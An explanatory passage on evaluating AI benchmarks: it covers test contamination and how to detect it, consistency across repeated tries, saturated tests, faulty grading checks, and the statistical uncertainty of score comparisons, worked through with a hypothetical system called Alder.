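*Contamination*, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, can raise scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean one.

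Testers can look for contamination by changing the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test on 89 software tasks with small changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

Drops of 13 and 16 points are a strong warning, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. A tester can check by giving both versions to people who haven't seen either. If people's scores fell by 4 points and a model's by 16, about 12 points of the model's drop would need another explanation.

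The sample also has to be large enough to tell real differences from noise. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six older models on 100 reworded questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The average score fell by 5 points, but two models did better on the reworded questions, GPT-4o by 9 points. Rewording questions shouldn't make a model better at law or biology, so much of the variation between models is probably noise.

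A model sometimes gives direct evidence of contamination by reproducing parts of the test, much as Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code without being told it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes giving a test question to *base models*, which have had only the initial training on text, and letting them keep writing after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Across many such runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems, including a typing error in one.

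The paper then marks every recited question as wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first to last among four models. The lower figure is probably too low, since ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without having memorized them. But a model can also benefit from having seen questions it doesn't recite, so its true score could also be below 68.6%.

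Private questions are the better defence. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which some models lost up to 13% of their accuracy on a private imitation of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But questions don't stay private if testers send them to a company that keeps users' data, so testers need an agreement about storage or a fresh set of questions for each test.

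Rewording test questions can't catch everything, because training data may already contain reworded versions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which training on questions with the same meaning as those in MuSR, a reasoning test, raised MuSR scores by up to 22 points but didn't raise scores on a comparison test. The paper recommends reporting a second test from the same field beside the main one. If Alder improves by 20 points on one tax exam and not at all on another, it has probably learned the first exam rather than become better at tax questions in general.

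### Is the system right every time?

An average score from one try per question can't show whether a system is slightly unreliable on every question or always wrong about a few. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to distinguish the two, with 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 families of four closely related questions. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

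Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models six tries at each question. They used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. This scoring is strict. If a model gets a question right on five of its six tries, four tries picked at random will all be correct only a third of the time.

| Model | Right on one try | At least one right in 16 | All 16 right |
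|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |

The middle column shows the models' best performance, and the last column is the closest to what a user can depend on. The five models average about 86% on the stricter measure. Differences between models also grow, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 when all 16 answers have to be right.

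If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.2% chance of failing on every try, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time because its failures are concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which users can learn to avoid. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right. These failures are harder to predict but easier to catch by running the system again and comparing answers.

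About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, most often by misjudging positions or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning barely helped with these errors. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. If Alder's clients send scanned forms or site plans, Alder needs a separate test for those.

People make mistakes too. Those who tried one question from each family were right 90.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, someone that accurate would get four questions in a row right only 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on all four questions in a family or on repeated tries, so the results don't show that people are more consistent than the models.

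The benchmark also excludes questions that fewer than three of four people solved, and includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. The first rule raises the human score, and the second probably lowers the models' scores. The benchmark is therefore much better evidence of how a model's dependable performance compares with its best than of how models compare with people.

Scale makes small failure rates matter more. If Alder were right 98% of the time, its 16,000 answers a day would include 320 wrong ones. A job that needed 20 correct steps in a row would succeed only 67% of the time if the errors were independent.

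### Does the test have room at the top?

A test is *saturated* when the leading systems get nearly everything right. FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, reached that point in little more than a year. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

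The rise is strong evidence of progress, but the test can no longer measure how far the best systems exceed people. Suppose a 100-question exam follows the item response theory formula with a slope of 1.

| Test taker | Ability above the exam's difficulty | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 2 units | 12 |
| System A | 4 units | 1.8 |
| System B | 8 units | 0.03 |

System B is three times as far above the specialists as System A is. Yet the exam separates the two systems by fewer than two questions, and both might get full marks.

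Faulty questions can lower the highest achievable score further. In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The leading score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that could reject correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that repaired everything correctly might score only 84%.

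A higher score is suspicious if the model may have seen the tasks before. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Models that had seen a task could pass checks for requirements that the instructions never mentioned.

When a benchmark is saturated, a tester can write harder questions or use open problems, which have no list of answers to exhaust. The old questions can still measure time, cost and consistency, as the results on *Humanity's First Exam* show.

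### Could luck explain the lead?

The questions on an exam are a sample of those a tester could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Suppose Alder gets 90 out of 100 tax questions right, and specialists are known to average 85% on questions of this kind. If the questions are independent, the standard error of Alder's score is

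√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 84% to 96%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for scores near 100%, gives 83% to 94%. Both intervals include 85%. A system whose true rate was exactly 85% would score 90 or more about 10% of the time.

The tester can say that Alder got 90% on this exam and is unlikely to be more than two or three points worse than the specialists. Saying that Alder is better than the specialists requires more evidence. If Alder's score stayed at exactly 90%, about 140 questions would put 85% outside the interval. But scores vary, so a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point lead needs about 360 questions.

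This assumes that the human score is exact. If it came from one specialist who answered a separate set of 100 questions, the five-point lead would be uncertain by about 9 points either way. Giving both the same questions usually helps, because the tester can ignore those that both got right or both got wrong. In the best case for Alder, it correctly answered every question the specialist did, plus five more. If the two were equally good, all five differences would favor Alder one time in 32, which is suggestive but rests on only five questions.

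Running the same 100 questions ten times would reduce the effect of Alder's inconsistency, but it wouldn't make the questions more representative. Closely related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the 100 questions were 25 questions in four versions each, and Alder always got all four versions right or all four wrong, the standard error would be 6 points instead of 3.

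Testing many fields creates more chances for a lucky result. If specialists averaged 85% on a separate 100-question exam in each of ten fields, and Alder were exactly as good as they were, it would have about a 65% chance of scoring 90 or more in at least one field. Alder's makers should therefore report all ten results.
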